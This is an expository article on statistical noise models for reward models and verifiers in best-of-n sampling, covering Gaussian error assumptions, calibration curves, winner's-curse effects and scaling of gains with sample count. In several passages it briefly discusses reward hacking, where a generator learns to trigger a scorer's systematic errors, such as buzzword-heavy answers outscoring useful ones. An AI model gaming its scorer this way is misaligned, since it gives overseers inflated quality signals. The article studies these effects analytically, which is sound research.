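# Noise models for learned reward models and verifiers in best-of-n sampling and search

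## What does it mean to treat a score as true quality plus noise?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. One model, the generator, writes n candidate answers to the same prompt, which it can do in parallel. A second model, the scorer, gives each candidate a number, and the system returns the candidate with the highest number. The scorer is the method's weak point, because choosing the highest score also favors answers that the scorer overrates. Researchers often describe scoring errors as random noise added to each answer's true quality.

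The two main kinds of learned scorer are reward models and verifiers. A reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people have marked the better one, to score the preferred answer above the other. A verifier estimates whether an answer is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the pattern for later work. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a generator, labeled each right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a verifier on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. When they varied the number of test-time solutions, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then began to drop. A downturn is a fall in the true quality of the selected answer as the number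 of candidates, n, grows. A noise model should help predict whether and when a downturn will occur.

### A small example

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored several answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has many right answers. The table gives seven of the answers they scored, with the scores from two public reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM. True quality, written R, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

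| Candidate | True quality (R) | Skywork V1 score | ArmoRM score | Skywork V1 error, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | 1 | −1.3 | 0.084 | +0.71 |
| Barbora Strýcová | 1 | −1.7 | 0.048 | +0.67 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | 1 | −8.2 | 0.042 | +0.09 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | 1 | −15.4 | 0.031 | −0.56 |
| Robert Farah | 1 | −19.3 | 0.032 | −0.91 |
| Jack Sock | 0 | −18.8 | 0.035 | +0.14 |
| Martina Hingis | 0 | −21.9 | 0.031 | −0.14 |

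If the generator produced all seven, best-of-7 would correctly return Djokovic under either reward model. If it produced only Farah and Sock, both reward models would pick Sock, who did not win.

The noise model writes the score as

S = R + ε

where S is the score and ε is the error, the score minus true quality. The subtraction makes sense only when both quantities are on the same scale, and raw scores have no natural scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that one can add any constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt and fit the training comparisons exactly as well. For the last column of the table, the Skywork V1 scores were therefore shifted and stretched until the right answers averaged 1 and the wrong ones 0. On that scale Farah's answer has an error of −0.91 and Sock's an error of +0.14, enough to reverse their order.

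*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same decomposition as the simplest toy model of optimizing an imperfect measure. The learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, so part of the optimization goes into selecting the noise. Auction theory calls this the winner's curse, because the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who overestimated the object's value most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to best-of-n, where the winning score tends to overstate the winner's quality. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) uses the model in its most common form, for a verifier that chooses among proposed actions. True reward follows a normal distribution, and the verifier's score adds a normal error that has constant variance and is independent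 of the reward. The scorer can then be summarized by ρ, the correlation between score and quality among candidates for a single prompt. When the error is independent of quality, ρ² equals Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(ε)), where R is the true reward and ε is the error.

### Where the randomness comes from

Most reward models give the same number each time they score the same answer, although the word "noise" suggests otherwise. A scalar reward model, which outputs a number directly, is a fixed function of the prompt and the answer, so sampling it repeatedly yields nothing new, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Viswanathan and colleagues use "noise" to mean a learnable function of the response, which behaves like a random variable only because the responses are random draws from the generator. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in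 *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, similarly hold the reward model fixed and define its error as the average squared error over the responses that the generator would produce.

The error distribution therefore depends on the generator, the scorer and the prompt. In the Wimbledon example, Skywork V1's errors would be −0.56 and −0.91 for a generator that named only the men's doubles champions, and +0.71 every time for one that always named Djokovic. A published figure for a reward model's "noise level" applies to a new generator only if that generator writes answers similar to the ones used to measure it.

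"Noise" often also refers to the variation between repeated scorings of the same answer. Some scorers are language models that write a critique before giving a verdict, and if the critique is sampled, the verdict can change from run to run. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured this by running several such judges three times on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers. The most self-consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. The error in a score has a fresh part, which changes between runs, and a persistent part, which doesn't. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) describes the usual remedy of sampling several verifications of each solution and averaging their scores. If the runs are independent, averaging V of them divides the variance of the fresh error by V but leaves the persistent error unchanged.

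The persistent part can be large even when the fresh part is tiny. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) re-ran language-model judges at temperature 0, which removes most sampling randomness. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts across runs (test-retest reliability of at least 0.95) but favored answers for their position in the pair. When comparisons were shown in both orders, one position won more than 60% of the time. Repeating the question to such a judge reproduces the same bias. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with people.

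Training also adds randomness. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs on each. On held-out summarization and dialogue comparisons, the standard deviation of the models' accuracy was less than one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidates, they picked different ones more than half the time. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports similar disagreement among ten reward models that share a frozen base model and differ only in their final layers. The disagreement extends to the score gap between a preferred and a rejected answer, so constant offsets between models' scores cannot explain it. A single deployed reward model reflects one draw of this randomness, and the result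 is part of that model's persistent error. Unless stated otherwise, ε below means the variation of error across candidates for one fixed scorer.

### Four assumptions in one phrase

The usual form of the model is "independent homoscedastic Gaussian noise". The phrase combines four assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

"Independent" noise usually means that the error does not depend on true quality, so a bad answer is as likely as a good one to have its score raised by a given amount. This assumption fails if, for example, a scorer systematically underrates correct answers that use an unusual method.

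The same word also covers errors that are independent between candidates. With a fixed scorer, a fixed prompt and separate draws from the generator, errors are automatically independent in this sense, because each one depends only on its own candidate. Independence must be assumed when candidates share text, as in a search that branches from a common beginning, or when the analysis averages over many prompts or scorers. The mildest form of dependence is an offset that raises the scores of all candidates for a prompt equally, because it doesn't change their ranking.

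An error is "homoscedastic" if its spread is the same everywhere and "heteroscedastic" if its spread varies. Within one prompt, an error that is fully independent of quality has the same spread at every quality level. Constant spread is a separate assumption from zero average error, because errors can average zero at every quality level and still vary far more among bad answers than among good ones. The spread can also differ from prompt to prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues assume constant variance to simplify their calculations and say that it likely would not hold in practice.

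The Gaussian assumption sets the shape of the error distribution, and therefore how often very large errors occur. A Gaussian has light tails, meaning that extreme values are rarer than under an exponential distribution, whereas a heavy-tailed distribution makes them more common. Because best-of-n picks the highest score, much of the outcome depends on these rare errors. If all four assumptions hold, adding candidates always helps on average, though by smaller and smaller amounts. How well real scorers meet the assumptions has to be measured.

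### The calibration curve and the best-of-n integral

We can write down the value of drawing n candidates without any of these assumptions. Let a candidate's rank u be the share of the generator's answers to that prompt that score lower. The rank of a randomly drawn candidate is then uniform between 0 and 1. Let the calibration curve Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates at rank u. The curve never falls if the scorer orders answers perfectly, and it is flat if the scorer is useless.

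Draw n candidates independently. The chance that all n ranks lie below u is uⁿ, so the highest rank has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The other candidates carry no information about the winner's quality beyond the fact that they rank lower, so a winner at rank u has average quality Q(u). Averaging over the winner's rank gives the expected quality of the selected answer:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

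Khalaf and colleagues used this change from scores to ranks to study best-of-n. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the identity in this form in *Whether or Where?*. The identity requires independent draws and no tied scores. When n = 1, the weight is the same at every rank, so V(1) is the generator's average quality. If answers are either right or wrong, that average is the base rate p, the share of the generator's answers that are correct. If the curve is the straight line Q(u) = u, the integral is n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one candidate, 0.8 for four and about 0.98 for 64.

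Scores enter the formula only through their ranks, so doubling every score, adding 100 or taking exponentials leaves Q, and therefore V(n), unchanged. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models' outputs after the experiments for ease of comparison, and they note that this has no effect on best-of-n. Taking exponentials would give the errors a much longer upper tail without changing any selection, so a claim that errors are Gaussian is always a claim about one particular scale for scores and quality. A noise model predicts the shape of Q, and two models that imply the same Q predict the same V(n) for every n.

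Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more candidate:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n candidates all rank below u and the new one ranks above it. A new candidate changes the result only if it beats the current leader, and the expected change is then the difference in average quality between their two ranks. Since the factor is never negative, V(n) can fall only if the calibration curve falls somewhere. The factor is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so as n grows, whether another candidate is worth drawing depends more on the part of the curve near the top ranks.

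Best-of-n depends roughly on the top 1/n of candidates. For large n, about 63% of the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ lies in that band. At n = 64, 47% of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. When n is small, the very top ranks have little effect. Gui and colleagues show that if two scorers have the same calibration curve except in the top fraction δ of ranks, their values of V(n) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of possible quality. A flaw in the top 0.1% can therefore change V(n) by up to 63% of that range at n = 1,000 but by at most 1% at n = 10, so a test with ten candidates would very likely miss it.

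### Why average ranking accuracy can mislead

Benchmarks for reward models mostly report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. This averages over all ranks, including the many that best-of-n with a large n hardly ever selects. A constructed case shows how far the two can part. Suppose answers are right or wrong, and scorer A has a calibration curve of 0.2 in the lower half of ranks and 0.8 in the upper half. Scorer B is identical except that every answer in its top 1% is wrong. The chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one is 80.0% for A and 78.4% for B, a gap that would look minor on a leaderboard. The integral gives these probabilities that the selected answer is right:

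| Candidates (n) | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 256 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

Scorer B does best at six candidates, and by 64 it is worse than taking a single answer at random.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model, meaning one with no ranking errors, is optimal for best-of-n at every n, so how well an imperfect one works depends on where it makes its errors. Selecting the best of several answers is a harder test than comparing pairs. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalize across preferences, counts an item as correct only when the preferred answer outscores all three alternatives, so a single misranking fails it.

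How often accuracy misleads with real scorers is less clear. In simulations where bad answers had the noisiest scores, Gui and colleagues found a downturn in a setting where ranking accuracy was as high as 0.828. Across 65 pairings of a real task with a learned reward model, however, low ranking accuracy was almost as good a predictor of where capping n would help as a direct measurement of the top of the curve (0.972 against 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A scorer like B is therefore possible, but in that sample most scorers with a bad top also ranked badly overall.

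### How far selection moves the output

Studies of best-of-n often plot results against a measure of distance in place of n. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over the answers that best-of-n returns, of the logarithm of how much more likely best-of-n is than the generator to return that answer. It is zero at n = 1 and obeys

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. The right-hand side comes from the same density as before. If every answer had its own rank on a continuous scale, selection would multiply the probability of rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. The bound is about 3.2 at n = 64 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

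Gao and colleagues, like many others, treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely, that is, when every answer has a probability far below 1/n². Long free-form responses often meet this condition, but short factual answers, like the names in the Wimbledon example, do not.

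The bound does not depend on the scorer's accuracy. A scorer that assigned a fixed, arbitrary number to each possible answer would move the output as far from the generator as an excellent scorer would, with no gain in average quality. KL divergence measures how strongly best-of-n selects, but the effect of that selection on average quality depends on the calibration curve.

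## What returns to sampling does Gaussian noise predict?

Suppose that, among a generator's answers to one prompt, score and true quality are jointly normal: each follows a normal distribution, and a scatter plot of the two forms an elliptical cloud. The calibration curve then has a known shape, and best-of-n raises average quality above that of a single random answer by

gain = ρ · σ_R · m_n

Here ρ is the correlation between score and true quality, σ_R is the standard deviation of true quality among the generator's answers, and m_n is the expected value of the largest of n independent standard normal draws. The number of candidates affects the gain only through m_n, which is the same for every scorer.

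### Deriving the gain

Let R have mean μ and standard deviation σ_R, and let S have mean μ_S and standard deviation σ_S. The best straight-line prediction of R from S leaves a remainder that has zero correlation with S. For jointly normal variables, zero correlation implies independence, so the remainder averages zero at every score. The average quality of candidates with score s is therefore exactly

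E[R | S = s] = μ + ρ · σ_R · (s − μ_S)/σ_S

Each extra standard deviation of score is worth ρ·σ_R in average quality.

Best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest of n normal scores, and that score averages μ_S + σ_S·m_n. Average quality is linear in the score, so the winner's average quality is the value of that linear function at this average score, μ + ρ·σ_R·m_n. The best-of-n integral gives the same result. The calibration curve is Q(u) = μ + ρ·σ_R·Φ⁻¹(u), where Φ⁻¹ converts a rank to the matching standard normal value, and the integral of Φ⁻¹(u) with weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ is m_n.

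The factor m_n grows very slowly. The chance that a standard normal draw exceeds a high value t falls roughly like e^(−t²/2), and the largest of n draws tends to lie near the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. Setting e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/n gives t = √(2 ln n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) derives the same gain for a simplified reward model and states that m_n stays below √(2 ln n), with a gap that shrinks to zero as n grows. The gap shrinks slowly and is still 0.44 at n = 10,000.

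When the error is normal and independent of quality, the earlier expression for ρ² gives

ρ = σ_R / √(σ_R² + σ_ε²)

where σ_ε is the standard deviation of the error. A scorer therefore has no fixed ρ of its own. If a generator writes answers of nearly equal quality, σ_R is small, and the same amount of error gives a lower correlation. The gain then shrinks twice, because σ_R also appears in it directly.

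### Why the error need not be independent of quality

The derivation uses joint normality and ρ but does not assume that the error is independent of quality. For example, a scorer that compresses its ratings might give S = 0.5R + 0.5Z, where σ_R = 1 and Z is a standard normal variable independent of R. Its error, S − R, has a correlation of −0.71 with quality, so it tends to overrate bad answers and underrate good ones. Doubling all its scores leaves the ranking unchanged and turns them into R + Z, the usual model with independent noise.

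The same rescaling works for every jointly normal pair with positive ρ. Multiplying the scores by σ_R/(ρσ_S) makes the error uncorrelated with quality, and therefore independent of it under joint normality. Within this family, whether the error is independent depends only on the units of the score, and ρ is the only property of the scorer that affects best-of-n.

*Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) gives a version with many features. A learner repeatedly picks one item from a fresh pool of K candidates. Each candidate is a vector of independent Gaussian features with equal variance, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner ranks the pool by its own estimate of the weights. On average, the picked item's feature vector points along the estimated weights, with a length proportional to m_K. The expected reward is therefore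 m_K times the reward's standard deviation times ρ, which here is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights. The proof assumes that the pool is Gaussian and that the estimate is made before the pool is drawn, but it assumes nothing about the estimate's errors.

### A worked example

Let quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, with averages of zero and independent errors. Then ρ = 1/√2, about 0.71.

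| Candidates (n) | √(2 ln n) | Average quality, perfect scorer (m_n) | Average quality, noisy scorer | Winner's average score, noisy scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 4.58 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 5.45 |

Under the noisy scorer, sampling 10 candidates raises the average quality of the chosen answer by 1.09. Going from 10 to 100 adds 0.69, from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.52, and from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.43. Returns diminish mostly because high-quality answers are rare. They diminish in the same proportions with a perfect scorer, since noise multiplies every gain by 0.71.

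Making up for this constant factor takes many more samples. To match 100 perfectly scored candidates, the noisy scorer needs an m_n of 2.51/0.71, or 3.55, which takes about 3,000 candidates. Replacing m_n with √(2 ln n) gives the simple rule that matching n perfectly scored candidates takes n^(1/ρ²) noisily scored ones. Here the rule gives 100² = 10,000, more than three times too many, because √(2 ln n) overstates m_n by 21% at n = 100 but by only 11% at n = 10,000. The approximation therefore inflates the target more than the noisy search's result. Searching 10,000 noisily scored candidates actually does about as well as searching 190 perfectly scored ones. The rule is still right that the number of candidates needed rises steeply as ρ falls. With ρ = 0.5, matching 100 perfectly scored candidates takes about 2 million noisily scored ones.

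A better scorer can therefore replace many samples. Cutting the error's standard deviation from 1 to 0.75 raises ρ from 0.71 to 0.80. At n = 100, this has the same effect as increasing n to about 260, and at n = 1,000, the same effect as increasing it to about 4,800. The more candidates a system draws, the more it would have to add to match a given improvement in scoring.

The loss from noise is a constant share of the perfect scorer's gain, so in absolute terms it grows with n. In the example it rises from 0.45 at n = 10 to 1.13 at n = 10,000. Such a loss can arise when a reward model correctly weighs the features that determine an answer's true quality but also gives weight to irrelevant ones, which act as independent Gaussian noise. Yu and colleagues analyze this case in an appendix, as a simplified abstraction, and prove that subtracting a suitable penalty for the irrelevant features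 keeps the expected loss below a limit that does not depend on n. In this setting, the growing loss comes from choosing by the raw score, and information about where the scorer errs can remove most of it.

### How far the winner's score overstates its quality

In the example, the winner at n = 100 has an average score of 3.55 but an average quality of 1.77, so the winner's curse is an average error of 1.77. When the error is independent and has mean zero, the expected overstatement is m_n·σ_ε²/√(σ_R² + σ_ε²), which grows at the same slow rate as the gain. As n increases, the winner's average score therefore rises faster than its average quality, although each extra candidate still raises both.

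In research on reward models, the standard reference for this effect is an identity that Gao and colleagues prove in an appendix. In the notation used here, it is

E[R | S = s] = E[R] + (s − E[R] − E[ε]) · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(ε))

They call the effect "regressional Goodhart", a term from a taxonomy of Goodhart's law. The law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The fraction at the end is ρ². When a score exceeds the average, a share ρ² of the excess reflects higher quality, on average, and the rest reflects error. In the example, each share is one half.

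The identity also gives a way to correct the winner's score, by shrinking it toward the average. If the winner scores 4 where the average is 0, its expected quality is 2, whether it was chosen from 10 samples or 1,000. Shrinking every score this way leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does not improve the selection. The correction matters when a system uses the winning score for something else, such as deciding whether an answer is good enough to show to a user.

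Gao and colleagues prove the identity under two sets of assumptions. In both, true quality is normal and independent of the error. If the error is also normal, the identity is exact. If the error instead stays within a small distance δ of its average, the identity holds approximately at any given score, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The proof treats the density of quality as nearly straight over the narrow range that the error can span. The approximation works at moderate scores but fails at extreme ones, where the identity predicts an overstatement that grows without limit, even though the error can never exceed its average by more than δ. With such bounded errors, the identity underestimates true quality when n is very large.

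### Why there is no downturn

If ρ is positive, each additional candidate raises expected quality, because the calibration curve rises everywhere and m_n increases with n. This holds however weak the scorer is, though the gains are tiny at ρ = 0.05. If ρ is zero, extra candidates make no difference, and if it is negative, they lower expected quality from the second candidate on. No value of ρ makes expected quality first rise and then fall as n grows.

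When each prompt has its own ρ and σ_R, the average gain is m_n times the average of ρ·σ_R over the prompts, so it still moves in only one direction as n grows. If score and quality are jointly normal on each prompt, differences in prompt difficulty or in how well the scorer handles each prompt cannot by themselves explain a downturn.

The model also predicts that every scorer's gain is proportional to m_n, so the gain at n = 1,000 should always be 2.1 times the gain at n = 10. Measuring the gain at one value of n therefore determines the whole curve. This is stricter than predicting no downturn, because a scorer's gain can keep rising but grow by less than this ratio. If the ratio for a real scorer is clearly lower, the top of its calibration curve is flatter than joint normality allows, and extrapolating from small n will overestimate the gain at large n.

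Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion about downturns from their mathematical identity. They observed true reward falling at large n, so they infer that the noise did not meet the assumptions or that something else also went wrong.

### When quality has a ceiling

A normal distribution has no maximum, but many measures of quality do, such as a grade from 1 to 10 or the share of unit tests that a program passes. For these measures, the formula ρ·σ_R·m_n must eventually fail as the number of candidates grows, because it would give a quality above the maximum. The prediction that more candidates never hurt still holds, as long as the error is Gaussian, has constant spread and is independent of quality.

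To see why, compare how plausible different quality levels are for a candidate with score s. By Bayes' rule, the weight of quality level r is its frequency among the generator's answers times e^(−(s − r)²/(2σ_ε²)). If the score rises by a small amount h, the weight of each level changes by a factor proportional to e^(hr/σ_ε²). The factor is larger for higher r, so the whole distribution shifts toward better answers. Gui and colleagues state the size of the shift exactly:

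slope of E[R | S = s] = Var(R | S = s) / σ_ε²

The variance on the right is the variance of quality among candidates with score s. Since it cannot be negative, average quality never falls as the score rises, and the value of best-of-n never falls as n grows. This holds for any distribution of the generator's quality. If quality is normal, the variance is the same at every score and the slope is always ρ², which gives the straight line again. If quality has a ceiling, almost all candidates with very high scores lie close to it, so the variance shrinks and the curve flattens.

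Average quality approaches the ceiling slowly. Gui and colleagues show that when the density of quality is positive at the ceiling, as with a uniform distribution, the remaining gap is close to σ_ε/√(2 ln n) for large n. Halving the gap then requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand candidates to a trillion. In their simulations with uniformly distributed quality and Gaussian error, average quality was highest at 512 candidates, the largest number they tried, for each of six correlations from 0.5 to 0.95.

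### A test with varying amounts of training data

So far ρ has been a given, but a scorer's accuracy depends on how much data went into training it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of preference comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. A learner sees the results of M pairwise comparisons and then chooses an admissible response, and its choices may diverge from those of a reward-blind generator by at most K, measured as KL divergence. Whatever method the learner uses, its expected gain satisfies

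gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Up to constants, the bound grows like √min{ln M, K}, because the proof limits the gain in two ways. The first limit comes from the divergence between the learner's choices and the generator's. A general inequality relates the averages of any quantity under the two sets of choices to this divergence, and for normally distributed rewards it limits the gain to σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data give no information about the rest. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible, so the learner can do no better than pick the best of about that many normal draws. This limit grows as slowly as m_n, with the amount of training data in place of the number of candidates.

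Aouad and colleagues also construct a case where the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when both K and the number of usable comparisons are large. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking of that set. Random mistakes in the comparisons do not change the form of the law, because a response's share of wins over many comparisons still shows roughly where it ranks. The practical advice is to let K grow in proportion to ln(pM), since a smaller K wastes information in the data and a larger K risks exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

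The limit from divergence applies to best-of-n with any scorer. If quality is normal, best-of-100 has a divergence of about 3.6, so it can gain at most 2.69σ. A perfect scorer gains 2.51σ, or 93% of the limit. The noisy scorer in the worked example gains only 1.77σ, or 66%, at the same divergence.

In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as a stand-in for true quality. It labeled pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt. The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, they computed the average gold score of the best-of-n winner at many values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gain over all n.

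They then fitted this peak gain with the curve a + b·√(ln M), using ten training-set sizes for each setting. R², the share of variation the fit explains, was between 97% and 99% with noiseless training labels. It was about 95% to 96% when they drew the labels at random according to the reward gap, which changed a third of them. Fits against M and √M were much worse, with R² of 57% and 80% for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. The results barely changed when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which gives high-scoring responses more weight instead of picking the top one.

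The experiments give good evidence that returns to preference data diminish roughly logarithmically over this range, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a fit using ln M reached 99.0%, compared with 99.2% for √(ln M), and with noisy labels the ln M fit was slightly better. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the two curves are almost linear functions of each other, so they are hard to distinguish using fits with a free intercept and slope. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, paired tests did favor the square root.

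The good fit is weak evidence that the proxies' errors are Gaussian. The upper bound assumes normal rewards but holds for any scorer errors, including skewed, systematic or quality-dependent ones. The curve is also fitted across amounts of training data, while the formula ρ·σ_R·m_n describes how the gain grows with n for one fixed scorer. If the proxies' errors were Gaussian, every proxy with positive ρ would peak at the largest n, 8,192, where m_n is about 3.8. The peak gain would then be about 3.8·ρ·σ_R, and the experiment would in effect measure how ρ improves with more data. That improvement would have to level off, because ρ cannot exceed 1.

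The gold scores were not exactly Gaussian. Aouad and colleagues plotted the scores of all 8,192 responses for each of four test prompts, which they chose without looking at the scores. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22 (a normal distribution has zero skewness). Scores for the creative-writing prompt were the furthest from normal. The square-root-logarithmic curve fitted well anyway, so a good fit to it is not evidence that quality is normal either. A direct test of the Gaussian noise model would hold the scorer fixed and check whether its gains at different n are proportional to m_n.

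## When would a scorer's errors be independent, Gaussian and equally spread?

The way a scorer learns gives reasons to expect or doubt each assumption of the Gaussian noise model separately.

### Gaussian shape

Many reward models compute the score in their last step as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers the network extracts from the prompt and the answer. If training leaves each weight slightly wrong, the error is also a sum, with a small contribution from each feature. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, weakly related contributions is approximately Gaussian.

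The central limit theorem's Gaussian approximation is more accurate for ordinary errors than for extreme ones. Suppose the error is the sum of 50 independent contributions of equal size, each with the skewed shape of an exponential distribution. The probability of an error more than two standard deviations above average is then 3.0%, close to the Gaussian's 2.3%. But an error more than four standard deviations above average is about eight times as likely as under a Gaussian, and errors of that size matter when best-of-n chooses from thousands of candidates.

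The approximation fails when one feature dominates the error. In the Wimbledon example, Skywork V1 gave the two men's doubles champions far lower scores than the other right answers in the table. Two names are little evidence, but a single cause affecting both would explain the gap better than many small, unrelated causes. If a generator split its answers between Djokovic and the men's doubles champions, the scorer's errors would form two separate clumps.

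Gui and colleagues suggest checking the error distribution by plotting, for wrong answers only, the logarithm of the share that score above each level. Wrong answers all have the same true quality, so their scores differ only through error. The curve falls more and more steeply if the errors are Gaussian, approaches a straight line if their tail is exponential, and flattens if the tail is heavy. The shape of the tail affects what happens at large n, but a sample of a few hundred wrong answers can't show that shape beyond its highest score.

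### Constant spread

The spread of the error is roughly constant if the scorer is about equally familiar with all the candidates. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, includes one that gives "familiar" a precise meaning. The method holds the network fixed and treats only the final weights as uncertain. For an answer with feature vector z, the uncertainty is

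u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

The matrix H is the sum, over all training pairs, of the products of the feature differences between the two answers, plus a small constant on the diagonal. If the answers in training pairs often differed in some feature, H is large in that direction and the uncertainty is small. A direction in which H is a hundredth as large has about ten times the uncertainty. Under this model, the errors are equally spread across candidates only if training covered the candidates' features equally well.

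Generators can easily produce answers that the reward model's training covered poorly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the prompt asks for a "brief and practical tip". The reward model gave 8.0 to a short, useful answer and 20.0 to a long one full of bold text and buzzwords. They argue that reinforcement learning makes such cases more common, because the generator keeps trying new kinds of answers while the reward model stays the same. They therefore model the reward noise as varying in size from answer to answer.

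Constant spread also requires scores that stay away from any limit. A verifier's probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. Suppose its errors shift the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1 in either direction. A probability of 0.50 then becomes 0.27 or 0.73, but 0.98 becomes only 0.95 or 0.99. Using the log-odds as the score removes this compression without changing the ranking, so errors can have constant spread on one scale but not on another.

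### Independence from quality

The error is independent of quality if the scorer's mistakes come from features unrelated to quality. For example, a reward model might give extra points for bulleted lists. If good and bad answers use lists equally often, and the bonus is always the same, this error is independent of quality. If bad answers use lists more often because lists make them look thorough, they get more undeserved points on average, so the error depends on quality.

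Work on verifiers often distinguishes between random and systematic errors instead. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier noise, defines an error as random if it depends on nothing about the prompt or answer except whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, and a generator can learn to trigger it. By this definition, a scorer that always gives the same answer the same score makes only systematic errors. Random errors can still depend on quality. For example, a verifier may reject 20% of right answers but accept only 5% of wrong ones. The bonus for lists is systematic even when it is independent of quality.

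When scores and quality have the same minimum and maximum, an imperfect scorer's errors cannot be independent of quality. If both run from 0 to 1, the error is zero or negative for a perfect answer and zero or positive for a worthless one.

If a scorer's errors are independent of answer quality, best-of-n never does worse, on average, than a single random answer, whatever the shape of the errors. This is because adding the same error to a better answer always gives a higher score, so a better answer is always at least as likely to win. Gui and colleagues found three reward models that did worse than random choice on MBPP+, a benchmark of programming problems. The programs that these models scored highest out of 32 candidates were correct less often than single random programs, by 8 to 17 percentage points. For at least some of the problems, the models' errors must have depended on quality.

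### Candidates like those in training

Each of these conditions depends on both the scorer and the candidates, so a new generator can break any of them. One example is a set of candidates that the same scorer has already filtered. Suppose quality and error start out independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer keeps only the 1% of answers with the highest scores. Among these, the error averages +1.88 and has a correlation of −0.82 with quality, because lower-quality answers needed larger errors to score high enough.

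Filtering by score does not change the average quality of answers at any given score, so the original relation between score and quality still determines how well choosing the highest score works. Training a generator against the scorer can do more damage, because the generator may begin to write new kinds of answers, for which the average quality at a score of 4 may be different.

### Scorers that predict quality have Berkson error

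The usual noise model treats the score as a measurement, with the error added to the true value. Statisticians call this classical error. A scorer that learns to predict quality tends to have Berkson error, in which the true value equals the score plus a remainder:

- Classical error: S = R + ε, with ε independent of R
- Berkson error: R = S + η, with η independent of S

*Estimation of a Heterogeneous Demand Function with Berkson Errors* (Blundell, Horowitz and Parey, 2018) gives an example from studies of gasoline demand. Economists often know only the average price in a household's county. The price the household paid equals this average plus a local deviation that is unrelated to the average. The paper adds that the same kind of error arises when people report their best prediction of a quantity they are unsure about.

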